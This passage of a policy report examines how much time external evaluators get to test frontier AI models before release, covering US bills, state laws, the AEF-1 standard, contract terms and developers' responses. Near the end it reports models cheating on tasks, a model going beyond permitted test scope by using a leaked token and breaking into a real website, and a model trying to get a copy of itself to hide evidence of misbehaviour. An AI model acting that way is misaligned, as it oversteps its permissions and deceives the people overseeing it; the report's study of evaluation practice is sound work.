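Similarly, UK AISI is not a regulator and tests unreleased models with their developers' permission. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies and a group of governments agreed that governments should have a part in testing new models before release, but the agreement was voluntary and set no testing period. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 general election promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but did not mention testing time.

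Under voluntary arrangements, the institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for a security reason, and a legal minimum might well have included an exception for such cases, but without a legal minimum the company did not need one.

The unpublished US framework could also affect UK AISI. If the framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, as Conner thinks possible, UK AISI might have to wait for American permission before testing an American model. A developer that wanted to give UK AISI four weeks might then have to delay its launch.

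### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

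| Bill | Status | Who tests | When | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | Independent verification organisations | Annual audits, and ongoing assessment of the largest developers (July version) | An emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk (July version) |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | Independent verification organisations | Before release | No approval from the regulator |
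| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before internal or external deployment | The Commerce Secretary judges the model unacceptably dangerous |

Hashim and colleagues do not mention a minimum testing period in any of the three bills. The bills would still affect testing time, because they differ in what happens if testing is unfinished by the launch date.

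The FRONTIER Act probably does the least for evaluators in that situation. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that version as pending in committee, and Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte.

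According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on LessWrong, the July version divides developers into three tiers, with annual audits and, for the largest developers, ongoing assessment. Because annual audits aren't tied to releases, a company that launches a new model every few months could release two or three between audits. Ongoing assessment suits that pace better, as long as assessors get each model early enough.

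That version also requires a transparency report before or at deployment, and lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and both can be renewed. Forty-five days include more than 30 weekdays, which is more than enough for a 20-day evaluation. But the Secretary must first have grounds to think the model is that dangerous, and the unfinished evaluation may have been the only possible source of those grounds. In the usual case, where evaluators run out of time without finding anything definite, the developer could go ahead.

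Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Unfinished testing would then delay the launch, whereas the default is for testing to end at launch. This works only if the regulator can refuse approval because the evidence is incomplete. If a few days of standard benchmarks were enough to satisfy the regulator, a developer in a hurry would have good reason to look for a verification organisation willing to run only those.

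Congress seems to be aware of this kind of problem. The July FRONTIER Act would require the government's auditors to report every year on whether the verification organisations are independent of the AI industry. Independence can affect testing time as well as conclusions, because a verifier that depends on a developer for future work may find it hard to insist on another week of testing.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies' own staff start to use them (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). At present, external testing can finish after a model is already widely used inside the company. Evaluators inside the company could also begin testing during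 training.

The draft would let US CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. Such a limit could give evaluators more time between models, though its purpose is to control the pace of AI development. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills and its delay the main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028.

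The bills also differ in how they would treat existing nonprofit evaluators. Under FRONTIER or MONITOR, a group like METR might qualify as a verification organisation and gain a formal role. The SAFE AI Act relies on government staff, so METR's access might remain voluntary, as it is now.

Setting a deadline for the regulator could undo much of the protection that compulsory testing offers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a policy blueprint in which US CAISI must evaluate models before release, but the developer may release a model if the agency has not finished by a set date. The institute objects that the agency's capacity limits how strong such a requirement can be.

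Suppose the deadline is 20 business days, a full evaluation takes one team that long, and three companies submit models on the same day. With one team, the agency can evaluate one model fully and let the other two through without testing, or give each model less than seven days. Although all three companies would have granted 20 days of access, active testing time would be about what evaluators get now. Without the deadline, the second and third companies would wait one and two months, which developers would understandably resist. More staff would solve the problem for both sides. The institute thinks that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch, which favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two.

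### California and New York

State laws already bind frontier developers, but they give external evaluators no right to access models and therefore no right to testing time. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with a federal draft whose main duties closely follow theirs. Under that draft, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model.

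SB 53 addresses external evaluators only through disclosure requirements. A large developer's framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its transparency report must include the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A company could comply by reporting that an evaluator was involved, even if the evaluator had only two days, or by reporting that it used none.

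This approach is typical of current policy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies an emerging consensus on rules requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Publication can put some pressure on companies to allow more testing time, but only if they have to disclose the number of days, and they can describe "the extent" of an evaluator's involvement without doing so.

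California could still ask for more detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how the state carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could set its own minimum testing period even if Congress passed one of them.

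## How could a standard or contract guarantee testing time?

A contract could guarantee testing time by specifying the number of days, which version of the model evaluators get, and what happens if the developer launches early. No published contract appears to do all three. The closest thing to a shared standard, AEF-1, describes 20 business days as "often necessary", but no developer appears to have publicly adopted it. Writing a number of days into a contract would be fairly easy, but it is harder to settle how to count those days if the developer replaces the model halfway through testing.

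### What AEF-1 says about time

AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems. The forum promised to release a new standard at its public launch in San Diego, according to *AI Evaluator Forum*, the event page from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. The standard's 26 authors include the heads of METR and Transluce, and the first listed is Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of US CAISI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates an update of version 1 to 4 December 2025.

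*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists Transluce, METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND among the forum's eight founding members. It also reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. The endorsement gives the standard some weight in Europe but does not bind developers.

As miclchen quotes it, AEF-1 says that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to carry out the stages of an evaluation of "substantially novel systems". This describes what evaluators need but does not tell developers to provide it. A developer could allow eight days for a modest update without contradicting the sentence, and "often" allows exceptions even for a new flagship. The number matches the example in the EU's Code of Practice, which came out five months earlier. AEF-1 may have taken it from there, so the agreement is weak evidence that 20 is the right number.

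The published policy of SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1 and has adopted it, shows the other conditions more clearly. They cover access and resources, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over its methods and analysis, transparency, and sensitive information. For example, SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on its results, and developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings. Charnock and colleagues report that AEF-1 requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question. It also recommends that evaluators see system prompts, information about training, known vulnerabilities and the developer's own test results, where relevant.

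An evaluator can adopt the conditions on independence and reporting by itself, but only the developer can grant access. SecureBio had already helped write AEF-1 when it got its eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. SecureBio's policy requires its reports to disclose the access window and, if the window was too short, the likely effect on its judgment of the risk, but it sets no minimum number of days.

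METR has long wanted formal access commitments. A May 2024 post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, quotes a statement from METR that it did not yet have them. METR now has principles for its work with AI companies, but an evaluator's principles bind a developer only if the developer agrees to them.

Private contracts may already guarantee testing time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which assesses evaluation projects against AEF-1, relied on outward signs of access because the contract terms were not public.

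### Do deeper levels of access come with more time?

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that developers and evaluators could cite in an agreement. Each level sets how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much information they get, and how long they have.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | Minimal, with more on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk new models |
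| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training on the evaluator's data | The same, plus detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, including full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or launches that depend on the results |

The levels distinguish depth of access well but testing time poorly. AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum, although Charnock and colleagues describe AL2 as offering longer windows. They also write that evaluators at AL1 lack the time to rerun tests or design their own, but elsewhere they say that 20 business days makes both possible. At AL3, evaluators need extra time to study the model's internal states and read more documents, but a developer could meet the requirement of "more than 20" business days by providing 21.

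The 20-day floor comes from Charnock and colleagues' reading of the Code of Practice as a requirement, when the Code gives the figure only as an example. It makes AL1 stricter than AEF-1, because it applies even to minor updates. METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would fall short of the lowest level. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. (xAI's survey answer for Grok 4 would be an exception, if accurate.)

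Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix levels, for example by combining grey-box access with minimal information. A contract would probably do better to do the same and state the number of testing days separately, because a label such as "AL2" would specify the depth of access but leave most questions about timing open.

### Which models does the guarantee cover, and when does the clock start?

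A guarantee needs a threshold for which releases trigger it. If every small update triggered a 20-day window, a developer that updates monthly would have outside testers at work almost constantly, and the evaluators would soon run out of staff. AEF-1's "substantially novel" is a sensible threshold, but someone has to decide which models meet it, and the developer has an interest in calling its model an update.

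One solution is to make the full window the default and let the evaluator agree in writing to a shorter one. The evaluator would compare the new model with the last one that had a full window, so that small changes could not add up to a large one without full testing. Evaluators have limited staff, which gives them a reason not to insist on 20 days every time, as a developer might fear. METR's approach to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also suggests that evaluators can tell when less work will do.

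The agreement also has to specify whether wide use inside the company, a limited preview or the public launch must wait until the window ends. In a 2024 statement, METR called for access commitments before developers scale up new models as well as before they deploy them. Access before scale-up would let evaluators catch dangers earlier, but they would be testing a model that is still changing.

The testing period should start when the evaluator has working access to the agreed version, because a signed contract or a login is little use if the interface fails. METR received the interface that showed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning a day after the first checkpoint, and a strict clause would not have counted that day. To stop an evaluator from delaying the start, the contract could treat access as working unless the evaluator reports a fault within, say, two business days.

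Advance notice matters almost as much as the start date. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the external testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as arranged at "fairly short notice". An evaluator that learns of a model on the day it arrives may spend the first week of a guaranteed month finding staff. A standard or contract could require the developer to announce the expected date a few weeks ahead and update it if training is delayed. The developer would lose little except some secrecy about its plans.

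### Which checkpoint counts, and what restarts the clock?

SecureBio asks for checkpoints as close as possible to the version the public will use, including its tools, settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got round them. A contract could give the evaluator access to both from the first day, so that testing one does not delay testing the other.

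A rule that evaluators must test the final version would make the developer hold a finished model for four weeks. Opening the window earlier would shorten this delay, but the model may then change before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that changes during a 20-day window could make the tested version too different from the released one. Developers have good reasons for some of these changes, such as fixing faults that the evaluators found.

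An agreement could avoid some disputes by linking each kind of change to a consequence in advance:

| Change during the window | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Fault in the interface, same model | Add the lost days and rerun the affected tests |
| New filter or other external safeguard | Retest the safeguards |
| Further training to change the model's behaviour | Rerun tests of behaviour, and a sample of ability tests |
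| Further training that may increase its abilities | Restart the clock, or guarantee a minimum period with the new version |

The developer knows what it changed, so it would have to disclose every change. The evaluator could check the effects by running the same tasks on both checkpoints, but a quick comparison would miss many differences. If each checkpoint attempts 100 tasks once and solves about half, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, assuming the two sets of results are independent. The new version could therefore be noticeably better without the comparison showing it. With 400 tasks, the margin is still about 7 points, though using the same tasks for both versions should narrow it somewhat. Even a precise match in ability would not show that the two versions behave alike when nothing indicates that they are being tested.

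### A worked calendar

In an invented example, a 20-business-day window opens on Monday 12 April 2027. On day 12, Tuesday 27 April, the developer delivers a checkpoint that further training has made materially more capable. The developer can launch on the first business day after the window closes. Business days follow the US federal calendar, which has no holidays in this period.

| Rule | Window closes | Earliest launch | Business days with the new checkpoint |
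|---|---|---|---|
| The clock continues | Friday 7 May | Monday 10 May | 9 |
| At least 10 days with the final checkpoint | Monday 10 May | Tuesday 11 May | 10 |
| Five-day top-up after day 20 | Friday 14 May | Monday 17 May | 14 |
| The clock restarts | Monday 24 May | Tuesday 25 May | 20 |

Compared with letting the clock run on, restarting it delays the launch by just over two weeks, and the top-up delays it by one week. The minimum of ten days with the final checkpoint delays it by only one day in this case, because the new version arrived early enough to leave nine days anyway.

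The rules differ more if the new checkpoint arrives on day 19. Evaluators would have two days with it if the clock continued, and seven with the top-up. A developer could exploit the first rule by handing over an old model on day 1 and the real one just before the end. The ten-day minimum prevents this because evaluators get ten days with the final version whenever it arrives.

In theory, a full restart protects evaluators best, but it gives developers a reason to avoid triggering one. If testers find a fault on day 12 and the developer fixes it by training the model further, the company must postpone its launch by just over two weeks. It may prefer to launch the faulty version with a filter on top, or to describe the fix as immaterial. For most models, a minimum period with the final checkpoint is probably the better compromise, with a restart only for a large increase in ability. Ten days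 is an arbitrary length for that period. The right length depends on how much earlier work evaluators can reuse, which depends on whether they already have working tasks and scaffolds.

Under the same rules, OpenAI would have owed METR 20 business days to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from the first checkpoint on 4 November 2025. Allowing for Veterans Day and Thanksgiving, the window would have closed on 3 December. If the second checkpoint, on 7 November, had restarted the clock, the window would have closed on 8 December, only three business days later because the second checkpoint came so soon after the first. OpenAI released the model in November, so the guarantee would have delayed the launch until December even without a restart. That would have been a long delay for a model that METR judged to be a low-risk increment, which is a good argument for a threshold that exempts minor updates.

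All these dates hold only if evaluators finish their analysis within the window and the developer needs no time to act on it. If the contract adds five business days for the developer to respond to the findings, the first three launches in the table move a week later. The last moves eight days later, to 2 June, because Memorial Day falls within the added period.

### Query limits and support

A guaranteed month of testing is worth much less if the evaluator can hardly use the model. An evaluator searching for rare behaviour is better off with five days at 1,000 runs a day than with 20 days at 100, because the shorter period allows 5,000 runs instead of 2,000.

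The contract should state how many tokens the evaluator can use per day and how many runs it can start at once. The allowance should belong to that evaluator alone, since testers who share an interface can use up each other's quota. Time lost to an outage or an exhausted quota should not count toward the guaranteed minimum.

A standard or contract needs to set a deadline for the developer's support, such as answering evaluators' questions. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lasted only two weeks, and METR waited from 5 to 10 November for OpenAI's answers to its most critical questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint a liaison to coordinate each evaluation, and they expect common standards to reduce the time both sides spend negotiating terms. They acknowledge that longer testing windows require more oversight by the developer's staff.

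Longer windows cost evaluators money as well. If a small nonprofit gets four weeks but can pay its specialists for only one, it gains some flexibility but not much testing. Payment from the developer would help, as long as it did not depend on the findings. SecureBio asks for-profit firms to cover the costs of some assessments and accepts no funding for others. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it would need donations to cover the extra work.

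### Who could shorten the window in an emergency?

Some exceptions to guaranteed testing time are hard to avoid. A developer may need to replace a model that attackers are exploiting, or cut off an evaluator whose systems have been breached. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute after a security incident, and a workable contract would probably have allowed at least a pause in access.

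If the developer alone can declare an emergency, the guarantee depends on its restraint when it is under the most pressure to launch. The contract could list the permitted grounds, which should not include a competitor's announcement, and require approval from either the evaluator or a neutral person whom both sides have named beforehand. The neutral person would need to be reachable within hours and already cleared to see confidential information. If there is a security breach, the developer should be able to suspend access immediately and justify it afterwards.

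An emergency exception could also let the evaluator finish testing after release. If a model has to be released on day 12 of a 20-day testing period to close a security hole, the evaluator could keep its access for the remaining eight days, and the developer could limit the release until testing ends. Testing after release can't prevent earlier harm, but it can still lead the developer to withdraw the model or improve its safeguards.

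### What happens if the developer breaks the promise?

Suppose the developer launches on day 12 with no emergency. The evaluator has lost eight days of testing but probably no money, so ordinary damages for breach of contract would be small. A nonprofit would also hesitate to sue a company whose next model it hopes to test. The contract could set a fixed payment for each missing day, but a large developer might treat the payments as a cost of launching early.

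A stronger contract would bar the developer from launching the model until the evaluator confirmed that it had received the agreed testing days. The confirmation would cover only time and access. If it also covered the results, the evaluator would in effect be licensing the model, and few developers would agree to that. Someone would still have to be willing to enforce this clause, and a court might not act before the launch.

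Public notice is less burdensome and probably more realistic, but confidentiality can prevent it. METR restricts information about evaluation timelines, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), and developers may have a contractual right to approve what evaluators publish. An agreement would need to let the evaluator publish the testing dates after launch without the developer's permission.

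The right to publish should also cover evaluations that a company abandons. Participants in METR's pilot assessment of several companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, could leave silently at any time, according to a reader's comment that cites METR's own footnote. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

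An evaluator with permission to speak may still keep quiet to protect its relationship with the developer. Publishing access dates automatically would relieve it of that choice. Every system card and evaluator's report could give the date of first working access, the date each checkpoint arrived and the date access ended. Readers could then see that the testing window had been shortened without the evaluator having to accuse anyone.

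## How have developers responded?

No developer appears to have publicly promised external evaluators a minimum number of days to test. OpenAI answered criticism of short testing by defending its methods, and later published guidance on how to test well. Microsoft lobbied against a draft of the EU's Code of Practice that asked developers to give evaluators enough time. Since 2025, several developers have let evaluators see more of their models and internal evidence, but it is much less clear that they have given them more time.

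### OpenAI's replies in April 2025

After the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told the newspaper that OpenAI had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are" (quoted in *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*). According to The Decoder, OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires steps such as training a model further to test for misuse, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks.

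In the replies these outlets reported, OpenAI did not give its own figures for testing times or deny that testing times had shrunk. OpenAI can fairly say that it broke no standard, because none exists, but the lack of a standard is also why some evaluators want a guaranteed minimum.

METR published its evaluation of o3 and o4-mini five days after the newspaper's story. It had tested the models "in a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds and expected higher scores with more elicitation, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a summary of TechCrunch's report. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. According to a later clarification to the story, METR had not meant that it had less time with o3 than with o1.

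The clarification is consistent with the published dates, since METR had only five business days with o1-preview. METR was complaining that its time with o3, though longer than before, was short for the work. OpenAI's denial does not resolve that complaint, because a company can test its own model carefully and still give an outside evaluator too little time.

### What OpenAI's guidance says about time

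In its November 2025 article on external testing, OpenAI set out its terms on confidentiality, access and payment, but not on the length of testing. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that are ready for the public, with deeper access when it considers this necessary.

The article describes one "multi-week" review, for gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify. OpenAI had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could do with it. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure to repeat it. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. A guaranteed month of ordinary access would not have helped these reviewers much, but the case suggests that OpenAI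 can allow several weeks for outside review when it thinks a question needs it.

OpenAI's "shared playbook" of May 2026 is mainly about how to run and report an evaluation. OpenAI recommends that evaluators publish the time a test took, along with the tokens, attempts and cost, but it suggests no minimum for any of them. However, it considers a low score a measurement failure if the model could have done better with a reasonable scaffold or budget.

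Two of OpenAI's examples show how much work this standard can require. The UK AI Security Institute raised the token budget for tests on its simulated company networks from 10 million to 100 million, which improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher budget. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after its staff found that some of the successes were cheating. Evaluators can speed up the first kind of work by buying more computing power, but for the second, people have to read what the model did. OpenAI does not discuss what should happen when a developer's launch date leaves too little time for either.

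OpenAI offers help that could save evaluators days. It shares advice on getting the best performance from its models, and it provides reasoning traces to evaluators who need them to look for deception. It also asks evaluators testing capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its coding tool. The result can be well below what a model can do, as METR found when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse with Codex than with METR's own scaffold.

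OpenAI has since said that it wants standards based on these practices. The disclosures it lists include the resources available to the evaluator. If a standard counted access time as a resource, readers could compare how long evaluators had, but developers could still keep that time short.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

According to miclchen, the UK AI Security Institute had short notice to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has acknowledged this problem, which is unusual for a developer. The acknowledgement evidently did not lead to longer testing of Claude Opus 4.6, which the institute had for only three working days.

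Other companies have said more about the kind of access they give evaluators than about how long it lasts. The table uses system cards and survey answers collected by the Future of Life Institute up to June 2026. Most entries rely on the companies' own claims.

| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Deepest access reported | Query limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, US CAISI | A version without safety training or filters | Above the public limit, but capped |
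| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters disabled | Above the public limit, but capped; adjusted for each tester |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and five others | A version without safety training or filters | Above the public limit, but capped |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Unreleased checkpoints, with the full chain of thought for some tests | Not stated |
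| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the three companies that reported caps gave a number in these answers, so it is hard to tell how much the caps limited testing.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind described how they protect evaluators' own tests, which lose value if a developer can train on them. Google DeepMind said it does not log evaluators' queries or the model's responses before release. OpenAI offers not to retain them if an evaluator asks, but said this is sometimes technically impossible with a new model. Evaluators may lose testing days if they have to negotiate such terms after the model arrives.

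xAI's position is the hardest to establish, since it reported the longest window in 2025 but did not answer the 2026 survey. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists xAI among the companies that have given it access and free tokens, but includes no evaluation of a Grok model among its published partnerships.

### The developers' industry body

The most detailed collective statement is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025). The Forum writes that developers engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It presents this as a description of its members' current and emerging practice rather than a standard, and does not specify a number of days for testing.

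The Forum largely agrees with evaluators about what good testing needs. It writes that reviews of a developer's whole safety argument work best with enough time for thorough analysis and for discussion between the reviewers and the developer. Reviews of test methods are most useful early, while the developer can still change the design. Attacking a model's safeguards by hand takes a lot of time, and even expert teams may miss new attack methods.

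The disagreement is over who should decide how long testing lasts. The Forum leaves this to the developer, which knows the model best and can match the amount of testing to the risk. But delays also hurt the developer. A guaranteed minimum would limit its discretion when it and the evaluators disagree about how much testing a model needs.

### Microsoft's submissions to the German government

In February 2025, Germany's economics ministry received a two-page paper from Microsoft's German subsidiary on the second draft of the EU Code of Practice, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. The paper objected to giving external evaluators, on request, sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access to models, arguing that these expectations "go far beyond the still-evolving norms". It carries no company name, but the German Lobbyregister's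 *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026) identifies the subsidiary as the sender.

Microsoft described the existing norm as access for selected assessors, before or after release, under strict security and confidentiality rules. That was broadly accurate; METR, for example, had only seven days with GPT-4.5 that same month. Developers usually gave evaluators little time, but that does not show the time was enough. Microsoft wanted the Code to recognise testing after release instead, through outside research, responsible disclosure of flaws and "bug bounties" (payments to people who report flaws). These can find problems that a short test misses, but only once people are using the model.

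In the same paper, Microsoft objected to the draft's expectation that developers commit a set percentage of engineering hours to this work. It argued that this would lock in current methods and weaken the incentive to automate them, and that the Code should specify outcomes instead. The same argument applies to testing time, since twenty business days could become outdated if automation made testing much faster. However, an outside authority can count days far more easily than it can judge whether an evaluation was competent. The final Code combines the two approaches.

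Microsoft went further in April, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It wanted external assessment to be optional, because the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing. The Code should encourage outside assessment before release only if three conditions held:

- The model poses additional risks compared with existing ones.
- The developer lacks the expertise to assess those risks itself.
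- It can find qualified assessors.

The final Code kept external testing as the default, but its exceptions for similarly safe models and unsuccessful searches resemble the first and third conditions. This does not show that Microsoft's lobbying had any effect. The second condition would have made a much bigger difference, since a large developer could nearly always say that its own staff were expert enough.

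Other industry groups also opposed compulsory testing. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that the Code's second draft had revived mandatory third-party assessment after EU lawmakers rejected it. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later accused large technology companies of lobbying to weaken the Code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

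Microsoft eventually signed the Code. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft signs up for European Union's AI code of conduct* (2025) reported in July that Brad Smith, a senior executive, had said the company was likely to join. Microsoft accepted a commitment to adequate testing time five months after objecting to a similar one, perhaps because the final wording was more flexible or signing brought more legal certainty.

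### Would a minimum window delay launches?

A guaranteed minimum testing time would delay some launches, but often by less than the full testing period. Suppose a developer finishes a model and needs 10 business days for its own safety tests and product work. If outside testing starts on the same day and lasts 20 business days, the launch is delayed by 10. If evaluators get a nearly final checkpoint 10 business days earlier, the launch doesn't have to be delayed.

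The second arrangement conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's advice to run open-ended assessments on representative models that are close to deployment or already deployed. Otherwise the findings may reflect quirks of an unfinished version. A short test of the final version avoids both this problem and the delay, but leaves evaluators less time.

### Who would support the evaluators?

Microsoft argued that compulsory assessment would use up limited risk-management resources when few outside experts were qualified and the science was immature. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

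This objection concerns both the length and the depth of testing. Each extra week gives the developer more questions to answer and more access to supervise, but the workload depends heavily on what the evaluator is doing. A team running its own tasks through a stable interface may need little help for a month, while a team inspecting the company's internal test results could keep several employees busy within days. The developer can reduce this work by writing its technical guidance once for all evaluators, as OpenAI has begun to do.

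The shortage of evaluators is a harder objection to answer. A guarantee would not itself produce more experts, and if every developer had to hire the same few teams for four weeks per model, those teams would become a bottleneck. Predictable testing windows would at least make it easier for the teams to hire and schedule staff.

### Could longer testing leak secrets or cause harm?

Worries about trade secrets mainly concern how deep evaluators' access goes, rather than how long it lasts. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to share only the minimum information an assessor needs and to protect training data and model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who learns a secret on the first day can leak it whether the testing window lasts three days or 20. A longer window does mean that more people must keep an unreleased model's existence confidential for longer,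 but non-disclosure agreements already cover that risk.

Security has been a more serious concern since two incidents in July 2026, which OpenAI (2026) described the following month. The UK AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills with internet access and with some safeguards turned off. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left public, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it tried and failed to make a server containing attack code reachable from the internet.

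The second incident happened at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for OpenAI. A configuration error gave models internet access, although they had been told they had none. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site.

In response, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, isolates and monitors them, and decides when to stop them. These changes mostly concern how deep the tests go and the environment they run in. The institute's evaluation began on 25 July, after the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release, so a shorter testing window before launch would not have prevented it. Longer tests give a badly contained model more opportunities to cause harm, but the institute noticed the activity three days into its evaluation and contained it within about an hour, which suggests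 better monitoring would help more than fewer testing days.

### What if rivals do not wait?

A company that waits four weeks while its competitors launch may lose customers, and the delay may not make the world much safer. Developers have reasoned similarly about larger commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. A testing window is much shorter than an open-ended pause, but the commercial pressure is similar.

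This objection about competition is a good argument against relying on one company's promise, but a weaker one against a rule that binds every major developer. If they all had to wait, none would gain by cutting the testing short. That reply assumes the rule covers the main competitors, and Meta and the leading Chinese developers have not signed the EU Code. Still, a company cannot consistently oppose a common rule by arguing that rivals would ignore a voluntary one. The objection applies almost entirely to the length of testing, since giving evaluators deeper access within the same period need not delay a launch.

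### What changed after the criticism?

The clearest change at OpenAI is that evaluators can see more. METR and Apollo Research have used the models' reasoning traces in their evaluations since GPT-5, which came out four months after the criticism of o3. For GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, OpenAI also told METR about incidents it had found by monitoring the model's use inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

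Doubling the testing time would not resolve a concern that METR drew from this. If a future model showed far fewer such problems, METR would worry that it had learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks outsiders cannot rule this out with a traditional test before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Anthropic has also opened more of its evidence to review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines the part of Anthropic's February risk report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence and a draft of its own internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR published its review in May, three months after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed. This gave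 METR time to examine the company's reasoning much more closely, but it did not give evaluators more time before that launch.

These changes followed criticism, but the criticism may not have caused them. Models were becoming more capable, the EU Code was taking effect, and evaluators were developing better methods, all of which gave developers reasons to share more. The later promises of employee-like access are also part of this move toward sharing more. However, testing time has not clearly grown, either in METR's evaluations or in the windows that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported in the two surveys.

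## Would other arrangements protect testing better than a fixed window?

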